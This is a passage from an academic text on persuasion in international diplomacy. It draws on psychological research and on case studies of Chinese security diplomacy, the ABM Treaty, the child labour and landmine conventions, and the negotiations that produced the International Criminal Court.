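Moral authority can make up for a lack of neutrality. The Red Cross opposes landmines, but delegates have little reason to suspect it of a hidden motive. Such authority takes a long time to earn and is easy to damage. In the talks on the International Criminal Court, the American delegation lost others' trust by behaving inconsistently. Moral authority helps more with claims about what is right than with claims of fact, because decent people can be wrong about how a weapon works.

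Checkel's third condition, that the speaker belongs to the target's own group, works in almost the opposite way to neutrality. A general may believe another general who says a weapon is useless but dismiss a pacifist who says the same, because he assumes the other general also wants to win wars. A speaker can't easily be both neutral and a member of the group. A mediator between two hostile governments needs to belong to neither, while someone trying to change one government's policy may do better as one of its own officials.

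People also believe those they like. In his review of the psychological research, Johnston notes that liking tends to grow with contact and familiarity, so diplomats who spend years in the same city may become more persuasive to each other even if their arguments don't improve. He adds that in close groups, most of what members hear from each other supports what the group already thinks, so an outsider who joins is more likely to adopt the group's view than to change it.

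Checkel's fourth condition is that the speaker reasons with listeners instead of lecturing them. A speaker who lectures implies that the matter is settled and that the listener has to change, and psychologists have long found that people resist when they feel someone is taking a choice away from them. A speaker who answers objections avoids this and also learns what the objections are. Learning the objections may be the larger benefit, although the two are hard to separate. The Council of Europe staff who reasoned with Ukrainian officials were also finding out what worried them.

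### Weighing the message or the messenger

Psychologists use dual-process theories to explain when the speaker matters. In these theories, people judge a message by one of two routes. On the central route, they weigh the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's title or the number of people who agree. The route they take depends mainly on whether they are motivated and able to think the matter through.

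Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman ran the classic experiment in 1981 with 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some learned that the exam might start the next year, and so would affect them, and others that it might start in ten years. Some heard strong arguments for the exam and others heard weak ones. The researchers attributed the proposal either to a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

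Students who might have to sit the exam responded mostly to the quality of the arguments, and the source made little difference. For students the exam would never affect, the source mattered a good deal and the quality of the arguments much less.

Later replications of such work support the theory but suggest that the effects are smaller than the early studies implied. A related finding is that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the quality of arguments. Many Labs 3, a large project, failed to reproduce this finding in 2016. In 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu reproduced it with longer messages and other changes to the procedure. Charles Ebersole and colleagues then repeated the improved version in nine places with 1,219 people. They also found the effect, but it was much weaker, and they could not confirm that the changes in procedure explained the earlier failure.

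Such results may not fully apply outside Western universities. In *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*, Ng, See and Cheung (2025) combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 participants. They compared appeals to emotion with appeals to beliefs and found that emotional appeals did relatively better in collectivist cultures. They did not study who was speaking, but their result is a reason to doubt that delegates from fifty countries will respond to a speech as Missouri students would.

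Negotiators have strong motives to think carefully, since they will have to defend the result at home, so the theory implies that they should attend mostly to the content of arguments. But they also need the ability to do so. A small country may send two people to a conference with four working groups running at once, and they can't study every clause. They will probably weigh the arguments on the few issues that matter most to their country and follow someone they trust on the rest. A respected speaker should therefore have most influence on subjects that listeners consider secondary, and with the smallest delegations.

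Agreement based on a cue also seems less durable. In 1951 the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. They attributed the submarine article either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, articles attributed to trusted sources changed far more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. Later research has found that distrusted messages become more persuasive over time only under particular conditions. Still, a delegation leader who wins agreement through prestige in the last week of a conference can't count on it lasting until parliaments vote.

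### Liking is not a reason

The psychological account counts cases like these as persuasion because a speaker's charm can change minds, but the Habermasian account does not, because a listener won over by charm has not yielded to the better argument.

Johnston thinks that scholars who borrow from Habermas have neglected extensive research on persuasion and can't say what makes an argument convincing. If they attribute persuasion to trust between the speakers, they have to explain the trust as well. His complaint is fair, but his remedy addresses a slightly different question. A theory that includes how much delegates like a speaker may better predict which of them will change their minds, but be less useful for judging whether they had good reason to.

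Relying on a source can be reasonable. A minister who accepts a forecast because the forecasters have a good record could give her critics that reason, but she could not justify accepting it because she likes them. Expertise and neutrality therefore fit both accounts reasonably well, at least when the speaker really has them, whereas liking fits only the psychological one. Group membership fits both only when the target trusts an insider because he knows its problems and shares its aims, and not when the target just wants to be accepted.

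### Chinese diplomats in security institutions

Johnston tested these ideas on China, whose government looked very hard to persuade. In the 1980s and 1990s, its leaders mostly saw international security as a contest in which one state's gain was another's loss. But China was also a novice that had belonged to few international organisations. It was joining them faster than any other major power, so its diplomats were meeting unfamiliar people and ideas.

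Johnston distinguishes three routes to persuasion. In the first, the central route, the target thinks hard about new information. The second works through the target's relationship with the persuader, and includes both authority and liking. The third depends on the target's own characteristics, such as how strong his existing attitudes are, how much he dislikes appearing inconsistent and how much freedom his superiors give him. Johnston accepts that the three usually work together and are hard to isolate.

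From this he predicts that persuasion should work best in an institution that is small enough for members to get to know each other and that recognises a few of them as having special authority. It should decide by consensus, which forces people to deliberate, and should exist more to discuss problems than to divide up gains. Its delegates should have some independence, as they do when a subject is technical or their superiors aren't paying attention. This list is close to Checkel's but adds features that governments can choose when they set up a forum.

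In *Social States* (2008), Johnston studies Chinese diplomats in several bodies between 1980 and 2000 and adds mimicking to his earlier distinction between persuasion and social influence.

| Process | Why officials conform | What a researcher should find | Main Chinese case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | They are new and copy what others do in order to cope | Borrowed procedures and language, adopted early and with little debate | First years in the Conference on Disarmament |
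| Social influence | They want status and fear disapproval | Concessions when others are watching, and talk of image in internal debates | The nuclear test ban talks |
| Persuasion | They have come to believe the argument | New reasons used at home as well, and support from the officials with most exposure | The ASEAN Regional Forum |

China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980. Its diplomats had to learn how delegations there organised themselves and wrote papers, and the obvious way was to copy the others. Taking part had lasting effects, because a government in such talks needs specialists at home to write the papers, and those specialists then have a say in policy.

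China had much to lose from the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and a ban would make it harder to modernise its weapons. It held its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to explain the decision. Chinese officials worried that China would not look like a responsible great power if it stayed out of a treaty that most of the world supported. They gave way to international opinion without necessarily changing their own view of nuclear testing.

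The ASEAN Regional Forum is a security dialogue that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations set up in 1994. It fits Johnston's description of a persuasive institution fairly well, since it had about twenty members at the time, made decisions by consensus and had a mandate to talk. Its guiding idea was that countries become safer by reassuring their neighbours and being open about their military forces, which was nearly the opposite of what Chinese strategists believed.

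The forum also had a way to separate a proposal from the government that made it. Officials could move a sensitive proposal to unofficial meetings, known as Track II, where many of the same people appeared in a private capacity. If the proposal came back, it was presented as the view of a group of experts rather than as an American or Japanese idea. Johnston observes that a proposal's source can cause more trouble than its content. Chinese officials said openly that the unofficial status of these meetings was a fiction, but they went along with it.

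Rival theories made different predictions about China. If realists were right, Chinese officials would keep seeing the forum as a tool for balancing American power and would hardly disagree about it among themselves. If China was responding to incentives, its cooperation should follow rewards or penalties, and if it had merely learned that the forum was harmless, its cooperation should follow reassurance. If officials had been persuaded, the reasons they gave should show it, and those who attended most should become the forum's strongest supporters.

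The evidence mostly fits persuasion, on a small scale. A senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that before joining the forum, China hadn't known what its interests were on many regional security issues, because nobody had had to study them. Officials who had first feared that others would use the forum against China later spoke of "mutual security", and in March 1997 China co-hosted a meeting on confidence-building in Beijing. Enthusiasm was strongest among the Foreign Ministry officials who handled the forum, and weaker in the armed forces, which had less contact with it.

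Other explanations are possible. The forum asked little of China, which could block anything it disliked, so China risked little by supporting it. Talk of mutual security also helped China criticise American alliances in Asia. And some of the enthusiasts may have held their views before they got the job, like the Commission officials in Hooghe's surveys. Johnston's expectation about internal disagreement is his best answer to the first two explanations, because a purely tactical change of language would not have divided officials by how often they attended. It doesn't answer the third. He also admits that Asia had too few security institutions for him to test whether different designs had different effects.

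In a review of the book, Foot points out that it deals with the socialisation of individuals and groups who then try to influence policy, not the socialisation of states. The diplomats who came to believe in reassurance were limited in what they could achieve. They did not command the navy, and China's later conduct in the South China Sea did little to reassure its neighbours.

### When the persuaders are experts

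Epistemic communities combine several of the speaker conditions, since their members have recognised knowledge and often know and respect one another across borders. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, says that members share principled beliefs about what is worth doing, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. They need not be natural scientists or come from one discipline. Their shared standards for judging evidence set them apart from a pressure group, which may have the same aims but no agreed way of finding out that it is wrong.

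Haas's explanation starts from uncertainty. Governments facing a complicated problem can't work out what to do from raw data alone, so they turn to experts to interpret the problem. How the experts describe it shapes what the government thinks its interests are. If experts in several countries share the same beliefs, their governments' policies may converge. Haas says that how far governments follow such advice still depends strongly on the distribution of power, and he cites a study of post-war economic planning in which experts could agree only on matters away from the centre of political argument.

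Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same issue of International Organization (1992), and Matthew Evangelista later traced the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). They describe what led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their countries against each other's missiles. This was an odd agreement, because protecting the population is about the most basic task a government has.

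A group of American scientists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, had worked out the case against missile defence by the early 1960s. They argued that an attacker could add warheads and decoys for less than the defender would spend on stopping them, and they made a subtler argument about who would shoot first in a crisis.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one side fires everything, 800 warheads get through, so the defence hardly matters. But if a surprise attack destroys 80 per cent of the victim's weapons, the victim has only 200 left to fire back, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first, and would know that the other had one too. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the scientists thought that defences could make war more likely.

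Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted the argument. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked past and present presidential science advisers and heads of defence research whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one. According to Herbert York, who was there, nobody recommended it. But Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the military, and that September McNamara announced a smaller system directed at China. Most of his speech explained why a large one would be a mistake.

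Persuading the Soviet leaders took longer. Soviet strategists regarded defence as obviously good, and Moscow was already building a system around the capital. In January 1964 Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against such systems at a meeting in India of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. The Soviet participants were unconvinced. A smaller group organised by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty continued the discussions with some of the same people.

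At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. By McNamara's account, Kosygin became angry and replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. The next month the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, secretly wrote to the Soviet leadership and recommended accepting the American proposal to limit defences. When formal talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, Soviet negotiators themselves said that missile defences could upset the balance and feed the arms race. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

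In this account, the Americans supplied the argument, but Soviet leaders could hear it from their own weapons scientists, who had the expertise and whose loyalty was not yet in question. Kosygin had rejected the argument when the US defence secretary made it. The Americans' main achievement may have been to convince scientists whom Soviet leaders would believe.

### Cost and strategic interest

A simpler explanation is that neither government wanted to spend heavily on a system that didn't work. The Moscow system had technical problems and could not have stopped missiles carrying several warheads each, which the United States was developing. In the United States, people living near the planned sites protested, and in August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping President Richard Nixon's version of the American system. Congress voted to close the only American site in 1975, almost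 as soon as it was running, though the treaty allowed the country to keep it.

Bargaining also explains some of the timing. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted to continue funding the American missile defence system. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on missiles, including missile defences. Supporters of the American programme concluded that the Soviet Union was willing to negotiate because it feared an arms race against better technology.

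Cost alone can't explain the treaty. A government that thinks its own defences are a waste of money can stop building them without an agreement. It needs one only if it is worried about the other side's defences. McNamara also said in 1967 that cost was not the real obstacle to a full system, which might have required roughly $40 billion, because he would gladly have spent several times as much on a shield that worked.

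Strategic interest is a stronger rival explanation, since Soviet leaders may have seen without scientists' help that an American shield would make Soviet missiles less effective. They were calm about missile defences while only the Soviet Union was building one, and became interested in limits after the Americans began. But they could also have responded by speeding up their own programme, as their stated views in 1967 implied. The scientists' argument gave them a reason to think that both countries would be safer without defences, and Soviet negotiators repeated that reason in Helsinki. American construction probably made the decision urgent, and the scientists' argument probably influenced it. It is hard to establish how much the argument mattered to the few men who decided, because the accounts of scientists who took part focus on the scientists.

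Even on the favourable reading, the argument changed only the two governments' beliefs about cause and effect. Both wanted to survive the nuclear age before and after they heard it. The new belief also didn't last in Washington. President Ronald Reagan revived missile defence in 1983, encouraged by the physicist Edward Teller, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

### Who picks the experts?

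Reagan's choice of adviser illustrates an old objection, that governments listen to experts who already agree with them. If so, a match between advice and policy shows only that the government picked advisers who shared its views. In 1969 a Senate committee asked the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, which independent scientists he had consulted about Nixon's missile defence system. He named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then told the committee that the two men had met by chance at San Francisco airport, and that he opposed the system.

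The government could easily have found supporters. Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the founding books of the arms control community, was by then a prominent advocate of missile defence. Even people who had started the field together disagreed, despite sharing standards of evidence. When experts are split like this, a politician can settle on a conclusion and then find an expert who supports it.

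The objection is weaker when the advice is unwelcome. President Johnson's advisers, who had worked for three administrations, told him something that made his political problem worse. Haas's contributors try to deal with selection by comparing a government's beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where an expert group was active with others where it wasn't. This is sensible, though an expert group may be active in a country because its government was already receptive. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research has examined single cases and concentrated on groups of scientists. Single cases are a particular problem here because scholars are more likely to write about experts whose advice a government took.

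Experts can also lose their authority when they use it to push for a policy. Ulbert and colleagues observe that even official expert bodies must look politically neutral, which restricts what they can recommend. This is difficult for epistemic communities, which Haas defines partly by a common policy project. Their members have influence because they seem to be reporting the facts, but they are united partly by wanting action on those facts.

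Public opposition had consequences for the American scientists. Several had testified against missile defence, and one member of the president's science advisory committee also testified against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. In 1971, a professional society of operations researchers had accused some leading critics of missile defence of misleading analysis, and the society's own critics replied that it had taken sides. A senator following the dispute would have had trouble finding anyone whom both sides considered neutral.

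Access to decision-makers also depends on a country's institutions. Risse's main explanation for why outside groups can influence policy in some states and not in others was domestic structures. In the Soviet Union, few people could reach the leadership, but a scientist who did needed to convince only a few men. In the United States, almost anyone could join the argument through Congress, the press and the universities, including the scientists' opponents.

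Scientists who fail to persuade one part of a government can sometimes try another. Several of the Americans who failed to stop the system inside the executive branch went to the Senate, where they came within one vote of success. Sakharov had no such alternative. The Soviet leadership refused his request to publish his case against missile defence in a Soviet newspaper. When his essay criticising such systems appeared abroad in 1968, he lost his security clearance and with it his access to the people he had been trying to persuade.

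## Do the conditions hold up across treaty negotiations?

Missile defence is a single case, and almost any feature of the talks could look like the cause of their success. To find out which conditions matter, researchers need to compare negotiations that differ in those conditions, including some that went badly. Ulbert and colleagues tried this, and their results support some of the conditions much better than others.

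### Seven negotiations, eight hypotheses

They chose negotiations by two criteria: how many norms and procedures the governments already shared, and whether the governments were mainly writing rules for a common problem or dividing up costs and benefits.

| | Many shared norms and procedures | Few shared norms and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly writing rules | Reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; child labour convention | Landmine ban; International Criminal Court |
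| Mainly dividing costs and benefits | EU talks on greenhouse gas limits; later UN climate talks | UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD); early UN climate talks |

The UN climate talks appear twice because they began with little agreed and later acquired a dense set of rules.

To compare governments' views before and after the talks, the researchers needed good evidence of who had said what. They had written records of the discussions in only four cases (child labour, landmines, UNCTAD and the nuclear reviews), and observed only the nuclear and climate talks in person. They filled the gaps with official documents, reports by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and interviews, but many interviewees struggled to remember who had argued what.

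The sample also shrank because the team dropped the EU case, where the data were too poor, and funding ended early, leaving some of the other studies unfinished. The 2004 paper's list of case reports includes none on the nuclear reviews or UNCTAD. Most of the evidence therefore comes from four negotiations, and three of those (child labour, landmines and the criminal court) produced the treaty that campaigners had been working for. These cases can show how persuasion might work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

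| Arguing should have more effect when... | Result |
|---|---|
| governments already share many norms, rules and procedures | Supported, but campaigners could make up for a lack of them |
| democracies lead the main opposing camps | No firm result, and some doubt |
| the talks are private and the positions few and fixed | Mixed |
| many liberal democracies take part, as speakers and as audiences | Mixed |
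| the talks are about rules and not about shares | Rejected |
| governments are unsure about the problem and their own interests | Neither necessary nor sufficient |
| the speaker is neutral, or has moral authority or knowledge | Strongly supported |
| the argument fits what listeners already believe or have accepted | Strongly supported |

Shared norms helped because nobody had to argue for them again. At a nuclear review conference, a diplomat from a nuclear-armed state lost the argument on one point when he seemed to question the duty to disarm under the treaty. The early climate negotiators had no climate treaty to cite, so they pointed to the agreements on the ozone layer. They quickly decided to copy that model by starting with a framework convention and adding detailed protocols later.

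But the landmine ban and the criminal court, two of the clearest successes, came from settings with few shared norms. Ulbert and colleagues attribute this to "norm entrepreneurs", who promote a norm, and "knowledge brokers", who supply facts about a problem. Such people can connect a new subject to principles that governments have accepted elsewhere. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers can credit a success either to shared norms or to campaigners who made up for the lack of them. A better test would include campaigns that failed despite having good speakers.

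The finding that arguments work when they fit listeners' existing beliefs has a similar weakness. Diplomats usually have several accepted principles to choose from, so a researcher who knows which argument won can nearly always find a principle that it matched. To test the idea properly, someone would have to predict before the talks which arguments will fit. The researchers did notice that speakers who kept changing the principle they appealed to lost credibility after a while, which puts one limit on this freedom.

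### Uncertainty and fair shares

The result on uncertainty is the hardest to reconcile with Checkel's argument. Governments that lacked knowledge turned to experts but didn't always act on what they heard, and some requested a study instead of making a decision. In the talks on child labour, landmines and the court, important governments changed their preferences after someone redefined the problem. The researchers concluded that redefining the problem worked regardless of what the governments had known beforehand.

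Uncertainty can make persuasion more likely even if it is "neither necessary nor sufficient." Suppose arguments succeed in six of ten negotiations where governments are uncertain and in three of ten where they aren't. Uncertainty is then neither necessary nor sufficient, but it doubles the chance of success. Checkel claims only that uncertainty makes persuasion more likely, and a handful of cases is too few to test that.

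Ulbert and colleagues are more confident in rejecting the idea that arguing matters less when governments are dividing something up. They accept that bargaining dominates once governments are negotiating the shares themselves. But governments first need to agree on what a fair division would be, and the researchers think bargaining can't settle this.

Suppose two countries have to cut their combined emissions from 1,200 units to 900. The rich one has 100 million people and emits 900 units, and the poor one has 300 million people and emits 300. If both cut by a quarter, the rich country may emit 675 units and the poor one 225. If every person gets an equal share, the rich country may emit 225 units and the poor one 675. The choice of principle determines how much each country may emit, and a compromise with vague wording will fail when someone has to fill in the numbers.

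The example also shows why each government will tend to find the principle that favours it more convincing. The climate talks give this some support, since the researchers report that the parties' failure to agree on fairness kept blocking progress for years. This suggests that the talks needed a reasoned agreement on fairness, but it isn't evidence that arguments can produce one. The researchers also cite the EU climate talks here, although they had removed that case from the project because of its data. I consider the old hypothesis doubtful rather than refuted.

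### Reframing child labour and landmines

Reframing means redefining what a problem is about, so that different facts and norms become relevant. The project's best examples are child labour and landmines.

Governments in the International Labour Organization (ILO) had long treated child labour as a result of poverty. On this view, children work because their families need the money, so a poor country has to grow richer before it can do much to reduce child labour. Campaigners outside the ILO spoke of the human rights of the individual child, but that argument alone would have had little effect in an organisation that deals mainly with social rights.

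The ILO's secretariat, known as the Office, made an argument that poor countries could accept more easily. It presented evidence that child labour also prolongs poverty. A child who leaves school to work will probably earn little as an adult, and his own children may then have to work too. A government that wanted development therefore had a reason to act immediately. In 1999 the ILO's members adopted a convention against the worst forms of child labour.

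In terms of Crawford's syllogism, the Office kept the goal of development and changed the claim about cause and effect. That probably made its argument easier to accept, since no government had to admit it had wanted the wrong thing. It also makes this an example of the shallower kind of persuasion, although Ulbert and colleagues count it as a change of preferences.

The convention was also easier to accept because it covered only the worst forms of child labour, such as slavery, prostitution and dangerous work. American pressure over child soldiers seems to have mattered too, since the final text bans only their forced or compulsory recruitment. By 2020 every ILO member had ratified the convention, but few governments would want to be seen rejecting a treaty against child slavery, whatever they thought of the Office's evidence.

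Governments had discussed landmines in UN talks on conventional weapons, where the main question was how useful mines were to armies and where any government could block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross then published a study that found anti-personnel mines had only modest military value. Mines also did great damage to societies, injuring people and making farmland unusable long after the fighting ended.

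The study changed a belief about facts, and the campaign changed how much weight governments gave to harm to civilians. A simple model shows why both may have been necessary. Say a government keeps its mines as long as:

military value > weight given to civilian harm × civilian harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state rates the military value of its mines at 10 and the civilian harm at 6, but gives the harm a weight of only 0.5. The weighted harm is 3, so the state keeps its mines. If the study lowers the state's estimate of the military value to 4, the state still keeps them, because 4 is more than 3. If the campaign instead raises the weight to 1, the state also keeps them, because 10 is more than 6. It gives them up only if both changes happen, because 4 is less than 6. This fits the researchers' view that new knowledge and a new normative frame worked together in both cases.

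Changing the forum made the reframing easier. In 1996 Canada started a separate process outside the UN weapons talks, and NGOs gained access they had not had before. Delegates who had mostly heard from soldiers now also heard from surgeons and mine victims. A year later 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The new forum mainly attracted governments that already favoured a ban or were leaning towards one, so its success partly reflects who took part. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty. In the model, mines still had a high military value for these countries. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all lie close to Russia, gave notice that they would leave. They had evidently come to see mines as more valuable again, and if they had once been convinced that mines were of little use, a war nearby had changed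 their minds.

### The weak draft of 1994

Scholars of persuasion cite the talks on the International Criminal Court more often than any other case, because so many governments accepted a court that could prosecute their own leaders. Deitelhoff (2008) gives a detailed history of the talks in *Deliberating CFSP*, a paper on the EU's common foreign policy.

In 1989 the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago proposed an international court to try drug traffickers. The UN General Assembly passed the idea to the International Law Commission, its body of legal experts. While the Commission was working, the wars in Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda led the Security Council to set up special tribunals for those two countries, and drug trafficking stopped being the main concern.

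The Commission finished a cautious draft in 1994. It proposed a court that would meet only when needed and would depend heavily on the consent of states and the Security Council. The treaty that governments adopted in Rome four years later went much further.

| Question | 1994 draft | Rome Statute (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a member automatically accept the court's jurisdiction? | Only for genocide; it chooses which other crimes to accept, and for how long | Yes, but it may opt out of war crimes for seven years |
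| Which states must accept jurisdiction? | Usually both the state where the crime took place and the state holding the accused | Either the state where the crime took place or the accused's own state, unless the Security Council refers the case |
| Who can set an investigation in motion? | Member states and the Security Council | Member states, the Security Council, and the prosecutor with the judges' approval |
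| Can the Security Council stop a case? | Yes, by withholding approval when it is already dealing with the situation | Yes, by voting to defer it for 12 months at a time |

The last row matters because it reverses the effect of a veto in the Security Council. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto the Council's decisions. Under the draft, a single veto could have prevented a case by denying the court the approval it needed. Under the Rome Statute, the Council has to vote to stop a case, so a single veto can keep it going.

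### Two camps and an undecided majority

By 1997 the negotiating states had formed two main camps. The "like-minded" states, which included Canada, most EU members and many African and Caribbean countries, wanted a strong court with an independent prosecutor. This group grew from a handful of governments to about 40 during the preparatory talks and more than 60 before the Rome conference. The other camp, made up of the permanent members of the Security Council and some 10 to 20 other states, wanted the Council to control the court. A smaller group around India, Mexico, Iran, Iraq and Libya wanted a weak court but rejected any role for the Council.

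Most delegations belonged to none of these groups. Many sided with different camps on different questions. When the preparatory committee began work in 1996, the majority leaned towards the restrictive position of the permanent members. By the time delegates left for Rome, it leaned towards the like-minded states. The text they took with them still had around 1,300 bracketed passages, each marking a disagreement.

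Deitelhoff attributes this reversal mainly to the like-minded states and a coalition of NGOs that had about 200 members by 1997. Besides lobbying, they changed the conditions in which governments made up their minds.

Many poorer countries could hardly follow the talks in New York. The subject required expertise in criminal law, and the committee kept splitting into working groups and informal meetings that a delegation of one or two people could not cover. The UN set up a fund in 1996 to help them attend, but it paid for at most two delegates per country. Many governments also suspected that the court was a Western project for putting leaders of weaker countries on trial.

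Between 1997 and June 1998, the like-minded states and NGOs held regional conferences in Africa, Latin America, Eastern Europe, Asia and Oceania, where experts explained the disputed parts of the draft to the people who would be going to Rome. Almost all the conferences ended with positions close to those of the like-minded states.

The like-minded states also changed the terms of the debate by talking about equality before the law and saying that the court must apply to everyone, while the permanent members talked about "political realities" and their special responsibility for peace. A delegate from one of the like-minded states later told Deitelhoff that this argument appealed greatly to developing countries, because the Americans seemed to want a court only for others.

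Both sides were appealing to accepted principles. The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace, but it also declares that all states are equal as sovereigns. Governments without a veto unsurprisingly preferred the principle of equality, which resonated with them but also served their interests.

### Five weeks in Rome

About 160 states and 2,000 delegates came to Rome in June 1998. Nearly two-thirds of the delegates had taken no part in the earlier talks, so the conference had to reopen questions that others thought were settled. Two weeks passed with little progress on the main disputes.

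The Canadian chairman, Philippe Kirsch, then began circulating papers that narrowed the options on each question, and asked delegations to respond. NGO observers recorded what every country said and quickly handed out the totals. These counts showed that most governments favoured a strong court. They may also have put pressure on the rest, since a delegation that learns it is in a shrinking minority has a reason to change sides even without hearing a better argument.

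Consensus still looked impossible, so Kirsch's office assembled a package. During the final consultations, France joined the like-minded camp in return for the seven-year opt-out from jurisdiction over war crimes. The United States demanded that the court have no power over citizens of countries outside the treaty. The like-minded states refused, partly because they already knew the United States would not join.

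On the last evening, India proposed an amendment to make the use of nuclear weapons a war crime, and the United States proposed one of its own. Either might have broken up the package. Norway moved that the conference take no action on them, and won both votes easily. Bedont and Matas (1998) report in *Negotiating for an International Criminal Court* that David Scheffer, the head of the American delegation, then asked for a vote on the whole statute, lost it, and sat stony-faced while other delegates cheered and hugged each other. The statute passed by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

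### Islands of persuasion

In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Deitelhoff (2009) argues that persuasion made this result possible. Powerful states opposed the plans, so a theory based on power would predict no court or a weak one. The court would also take a great deal of sovereignty from its members in return for uncertain benefits, and a theory based on fixed interests could not easily explain why so many governments accepted this. She concludes that governments' interests shifted during the talks.

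Her model explains how this could happen even in a setting as unpromising as a treaty negotiation. She describes "islands of persuasion" within ordinary bargaining, where reasons count for more than usual. Weaker actors can help create them by changing the normative setting (the principles that participants treat as relevant) and the institutional setting (including who takes part, where they meet and what they know).

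Talk of equality during the campaign for the court made it harder for the permanent members to present their privileges as simple realism. The campaign's regional conferences, which the major powers did not dominate, gave small delegations enough knowledge to judge arguments for themselves. These changes brought the talks somewhat closer to Habermas's ideal conditions.

These negotiations fit Checkel's conditions less well. The campaigners wanted publicity, and the open meetings had more effect than the private ones, which counts against his condition about privacy. But many of the undecided delegates were novices, which supports his condition about inexperience, and the regional conferences offered explanations from experts rather than demands from a great power, which supports the one about serious reasoning.

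To measure the shift, Deitelhoff analysed the content of governments' statements from 1994 to 1998. The UN kept no minutes of most of the negotiations, so she used summary records of the General Assembly's legal committee (the Sixth Committee), where governments commented on the talks every autumn. Gissel (2018), in *A Different Kind of Court*, notes that Deitelhoff reports the positions of the two main camps but not those of individual countries.

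The majority view can change without anyone being persuaded, because new governments may join the discussion. Suppose 40 governments speak one year, and 15 of them want a strong court. Three years later the same 40 repeat their views, and another 35 speak for the first time, of whom 30 want a strong court. Support among the governments speaking has risen from 38 to 60 per cent.

Something like this may have affected the real figures. Gissel lists the African states that spoke about the court in the Sixth Committee each year. Fourteen did so in 1997, the last session before Rome, and only seven of those had also spoken in 1994. To show persuasion, a researcher would have to follow the same governments from year to year and find that they had changed their positions.

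### What African governments already wanted

Gissel examined 148 statements that 34 African governments made between 1993 and 2003. Twenty-four of the governments stressed that the court must be independent, and they had been saying so from the start. In 1993, four years before the first regional conferences, Gabon's delegate was astonished that the draft would let states and the Security Council limit the court's freedom.

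Her evidence weakens the claim that the like-minded states gave African governments a new goal. Many African governments seem to have wanted an independent court before anybody tried to persuade them. The campaign may have changed their strategy by showing them that the like-minded position was the closest to their own. It may also have encouraged governments with similar views to speak up. African states had themselves asked for the fund that helped poorer countries attend.

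The evidence doesn't rule out persuasion. Ten African governments opposed any role for the Security Council, and ten accepted one under certain conditions. Most of those that discussed national courts wanted these courts to come first, and preferred more protection for sovereignty than the Rome Statute gave. Governments that joined the like-minded camp despite such reservations may have changed their minds. Gissel warns that her method can't detect insincere statements, and few African delegations attended the early meetings, so the records contain little about what the others thought.

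Self-interest may also explain some of the support, since a government fighting rebels could expect the court to prosecute its enemies. The governments of Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic invited the court's first three investigations. This is only suggestive, because the invitations came years after Rome, and governments may have discovered the court's uses after they joined. But it makes the benefits of membership look less uncertain than Deitelhoff assumes.

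### Deals, elections and absent powers

Bargaining is the better explanation for France, which changed camps and got its opt-out in the same few days. Britain had changed camps in 1997, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. That election may have changed British policy more than any argument in New York did, much as Germany's citizenship law changed after its 1998 election. Both cases can be explained without persuasion, but they don't rule it out, since the new British ministers still had to decide that a court was a good idea.

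Kirsch himself, writing with Oosterveld in *Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century*, says that the statute reflects compromises made throughout the negotiations. In her 2008 paper, Deitelhoff also describes it as a compromise that EU members could all share despite their different interests, and says that deliberation strengthened their agreement afterwards. This is compatible with her later article if persuasion built the majority before Rome and bargaining brought in some of the reluctant states at the end. The vote of 120 to 7 therefore doesn't show how many governments had been convinced.

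However, coalition bargaining does not easily explain why the undecided majority moved away from the American position over time. The like-minded states had little to offer dozens of small countries in return for their support, and the United States had much more, so rewards and threats should have moved the majority towards its position. The campaigners' explanations and their appeal to equality probably influenced governments that had not yet worked out a position, even if many of these governments were already sympathetic.

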